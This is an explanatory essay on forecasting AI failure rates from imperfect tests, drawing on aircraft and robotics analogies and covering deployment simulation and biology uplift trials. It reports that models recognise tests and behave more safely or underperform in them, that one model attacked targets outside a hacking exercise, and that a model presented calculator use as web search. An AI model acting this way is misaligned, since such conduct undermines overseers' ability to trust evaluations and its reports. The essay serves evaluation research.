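Since 2001, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has held Drag Prediction Workshops, where teams simulate the same aircraft shape and compare their answers. The 2009 workshop used a NASA model airliner that nobody had yet tested in a wind tunnel, so no team could adjust its simulation to match a known result. NASA ran the tunnel tests the following year. Researchers later traced part of the disagreement between the simulations and the tests to the physical model. Its wing twisted under load and its support disturbed the air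 around it, and the simulations had left out both effects.

Flight tests have errors too. No instrument measures an aircraft's drag directly in flight, so engineers work it out from the engines' estimated thrust. But test pilots can fly the real aircraft, in conditions the engineers choose, before it carries any passengers.

An AI laboratory can rarely do the same. It learns the failure rate in real use only after release, and the evidence is mostly private conversations that outsiders can't read. Testing the most serious risks directly would be unethical. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026) point out that researchers can't have people develop biological weapons to see whether a model helps, so they have to use safer tasks and hope the results carry over. Such trials can also take months, by which time the laboratory may have a newer model.

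### An error that both tests share

The results of the two tests can be written as:

- cheap result = true rate + shared error + the cheap test's own error
- expert result = true rate + shared error

Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared error. The correction therefore removes only the cheap test's own error.

For example, suppose a model fails on 5% of real tasks. It recognises half of the simulated tasks as tests and behaves safely on those, so it fails on only 2.5% of simulated tasks. An automated judge flags 6% of the transcripts, and experts who read a random sample find the correct rate of 2.5%. The correction lowers the judge's figure by 3.5 percentage points to 2.5%, which is half the failure rate on real tasks. The experts have made no mistakes, because the model did behave safely in the tests it recognised.

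Automated tests and the experts' own red-teaming both usually take place before release, often with the same artificial tools and accounts, so a model may recognise both. If it recognised only the automated test, the difference between the two results would reveal some of the problem.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They showed a separate copy of GPT-5.2 transcripts of the model from real conversations and from conventional tests, and asked it which were which. They also used two other automated monitors, one to look for metagaming (reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model) and one to look for explicit reasoning that the model was in an alignment test.

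| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The first row shows only that a model can tell tests from real use when asked. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The other rows are more worrying because they come from the model's unprompted reasoning during the task.

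Training can make models show awareness of being tested more often. In one training run described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the share of responses showing this awareness rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. The talk also describes an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests made misaligned behaviour more common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites further causal evidence from Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions.

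A laboratory could try to correct its results for test recognition, but the size of the correction would be hard to estimate. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance. They compared several measures of recognition, of its effect on behaviour and of how easily it could be controlled. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was significant, so a model that is good at spotting tests doesn't necessarily behave very differently in them.

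The direction of the error also varies. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models that were told they were being evaluated distorted information less and took fewer risky paths, but also underperformed slightly more. A test of harmful behaviour would then make a model look safer than it is, and a test of dangerous capability would make it look less capable than it is.

A model may also take risks because it thinks its surroundings are simulated. The UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. According to OpenAI, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected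 its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the 12% rate overstates the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their instructions, so a model's belief that a target is fake is not much of a safeguard.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator couldn't interpret the results. Laboratories can drop the transcripts in which a model mentions a test, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a model trained to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning could still infer that it was in one nearly as well as before.

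### Forecasting failures from replayed conversations

Laboratories can avoid many of these cues by testing a new model on real conversations. OpenAI already does this with Challenging Prompts, its benchmark of difficult conversations, but the benchmark doesn't represent ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues used a random sample instead. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take random conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
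2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated judge count each kind of failure, and use the rates as forecasts.
4. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

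OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of failure rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 failures in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For failures whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the kinds of failure that the Challenging Prompts also cover, forecasts from the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and those from the prompts 54%, barely better than guessing.

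A much simpler forecast, that nothing would change from the previous model, did nearly as well overall. It was more accurate than the simulation for 9 of the 20 kinds of failure, and the simulation's average score was no better. Most of the simulation's advantage came from the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, where it was more accurate for 8. A laboratory most needs to know about those 11 kinds, but it can't identify them in advance.

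The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. This let them separate two sources of error:

forecast / real rate = (effect of using old conversations) × (effect of the simulated environment)

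For instance, if the old conversations raise the rate by half and the simulated environment cuts it to a third, the forecast will be half the real rate. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5.

Like NASA's discovery of the twisted wing, that comparison shows which part of the test to improve. The laboratory could also use it to correct forecasts. If replaying the current model's conversations gives half its real failure rate, the laboratory could double the forecast for the next model. That assumes the environment will distort the next model's behaviour by the same factor, which is risky for the same reasons as reusing a judge's old error rates.

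The replayed conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

But an automated judge produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If it misses half of all deceptive replies, both figures will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore validates the simulation but not the judge, and correcting the rates would still require expert labels on a random sample of real conversations. Some of these judgements also rely on the model's private reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model is doing.

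The forecasts cover only part of real use. OpenAI left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed it to use their data. It also says the method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Outsiders can do a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the predictions from public chats were within about a factor of ten. That may be enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to compare similar models.

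AI agents are harder to replay because they read files, run programs and change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had only basic information, a judge picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

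OpenAI used the same approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, and flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. If the flags are independent, Astra's rate is between about 30% and 69% lower, with 95% confidence. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Leaving out every task where either model showed such awareness made Astra's advantage slightly larger, so openly recognising the test doesn't seem to explain it. A judge picked Astra's simulated runs as the real ones 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was a little less convincing than for the earlier model.

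A laboratory can also simulate the user when there is no real conversation to replay. *DIAL* (2025) proposes judging simulated users by whether a chatbot fails with them as often, and in the same ways, as with real people. This is a better standard than whether the simulated messages sound human, but a laboratory can apply it only to products that already have real users.

### Biology quizzes and laboratory trials

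AI labs cannot wait for real use to find out whether their models help people make biological weapons. Their usual cheap test is a quiz. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that automatically graded quizzes made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Models do very well on expert tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, experts with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of these experts, according to METR (2026).

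AI models also help novices a lot on quizzes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with internet access scored 5.1% on the virology test, and those who also had AI models scored 27.7%. The exception was a long written task, where both groups received the key scientific paper and did about equally well.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a more realistic test, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet. But the test assessed only written plans. When Anthropic tested eight people on basic laboratory work in 2024, it saw no benefit from Claude, partly because everybody did surprisingly well.

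Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. They were trained only in safety and in using AI models, and the staff who graded the results didn't know who had used AI.

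| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology quiz (separate study) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit, because the 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

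They then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. AI probably helped, then, but much less than the quiz results suggest. Specialists also overestimated the benefit. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and biology experts in advance, who forecast 12% without AI and 27% with it.

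Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert-written quiz question already contains the right technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to show than to describe.

Part of the problem was that the models often gave participants incorrect advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found from the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They also found that newer models get more of this advice right. The participants used models from the summer of 2025, so the trial's result may already be out of date.

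Ho and Berg note that a laboratory trial can overstate the real danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it because attackers may be more determined and have more time than the trial's participants.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to fit a formula that predicts uplift, defined as performance with AI divided by performance without it, from a model's quiz scores. Human trials would then serve as spot checks, much like an engineer's high-fidelity runs. But one quiz study and one laboratory trial provide only enough data to calculate a ratio. Novices' quiz scores rose by a factor of 5.4 and their laboratory success by an estimated 1.4, so the multiplicative correction is about 0.26. If a new model raised quiz scores tenfold, the corrected forecast would be that laboratory success rises by a factor of 2.6, with a range from 1.4 to 4.8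 from the trial's uncertainty alone. Even that range assumes the ratio stays the same as models improve, and the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found are a good reason to think it won't.

### Robots and cars

Robot tests suit these methods much better. An engineer can put a mug in the same position in a simulation and on a real table, run the same control program in both, and see whether the robot picks it up. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to such pairs in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They ran many simulated trials of robot arms with varied objects and starting positions, then used a few paired physical trials to correct the simulated average. This reduced the number of physical trials needed for a similar margin of error by more than 20% to 25%.

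Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used paired simulated and real runs as control variates for self-driving and a four-legged robot, and needed fewer real runs for the same precision (*Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation*).

A saving of 20% to 25% is modest for such a favourable case. The earlier control variate formula gives the same saving when ρ² is 0.2 to 0.25 and simulated runs are unlimited.

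These tests also meet conditions that language-model tests often don't. The physical trial is the event of interest, or very close to it, and anybody can see whether the robot dropped the mug. The engineer can draw objects and positions at random from a known range, while nobody has a list of the requests future attackers will make. There is no obvious reason for the control program to behave differently in a test. A failed laboratory trial does little damage, such as breaking a mug, so the engineer can collect the physical results before selling the robot.

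A language-model laboratory could get closer to this with a staged release. It could give the new model to a small random share of users, replay the same conversations in its simulation, and have experts label a random sample of both. Each conversation would then have a simulated result and a real one, which the laboratory could use to correct the forecast before releasing the model to everyone else. This would suit common failures that do little harm, such as false claims about having searched the web, but not help with biological weapons, where the laboratory can't accept even a few real failures.
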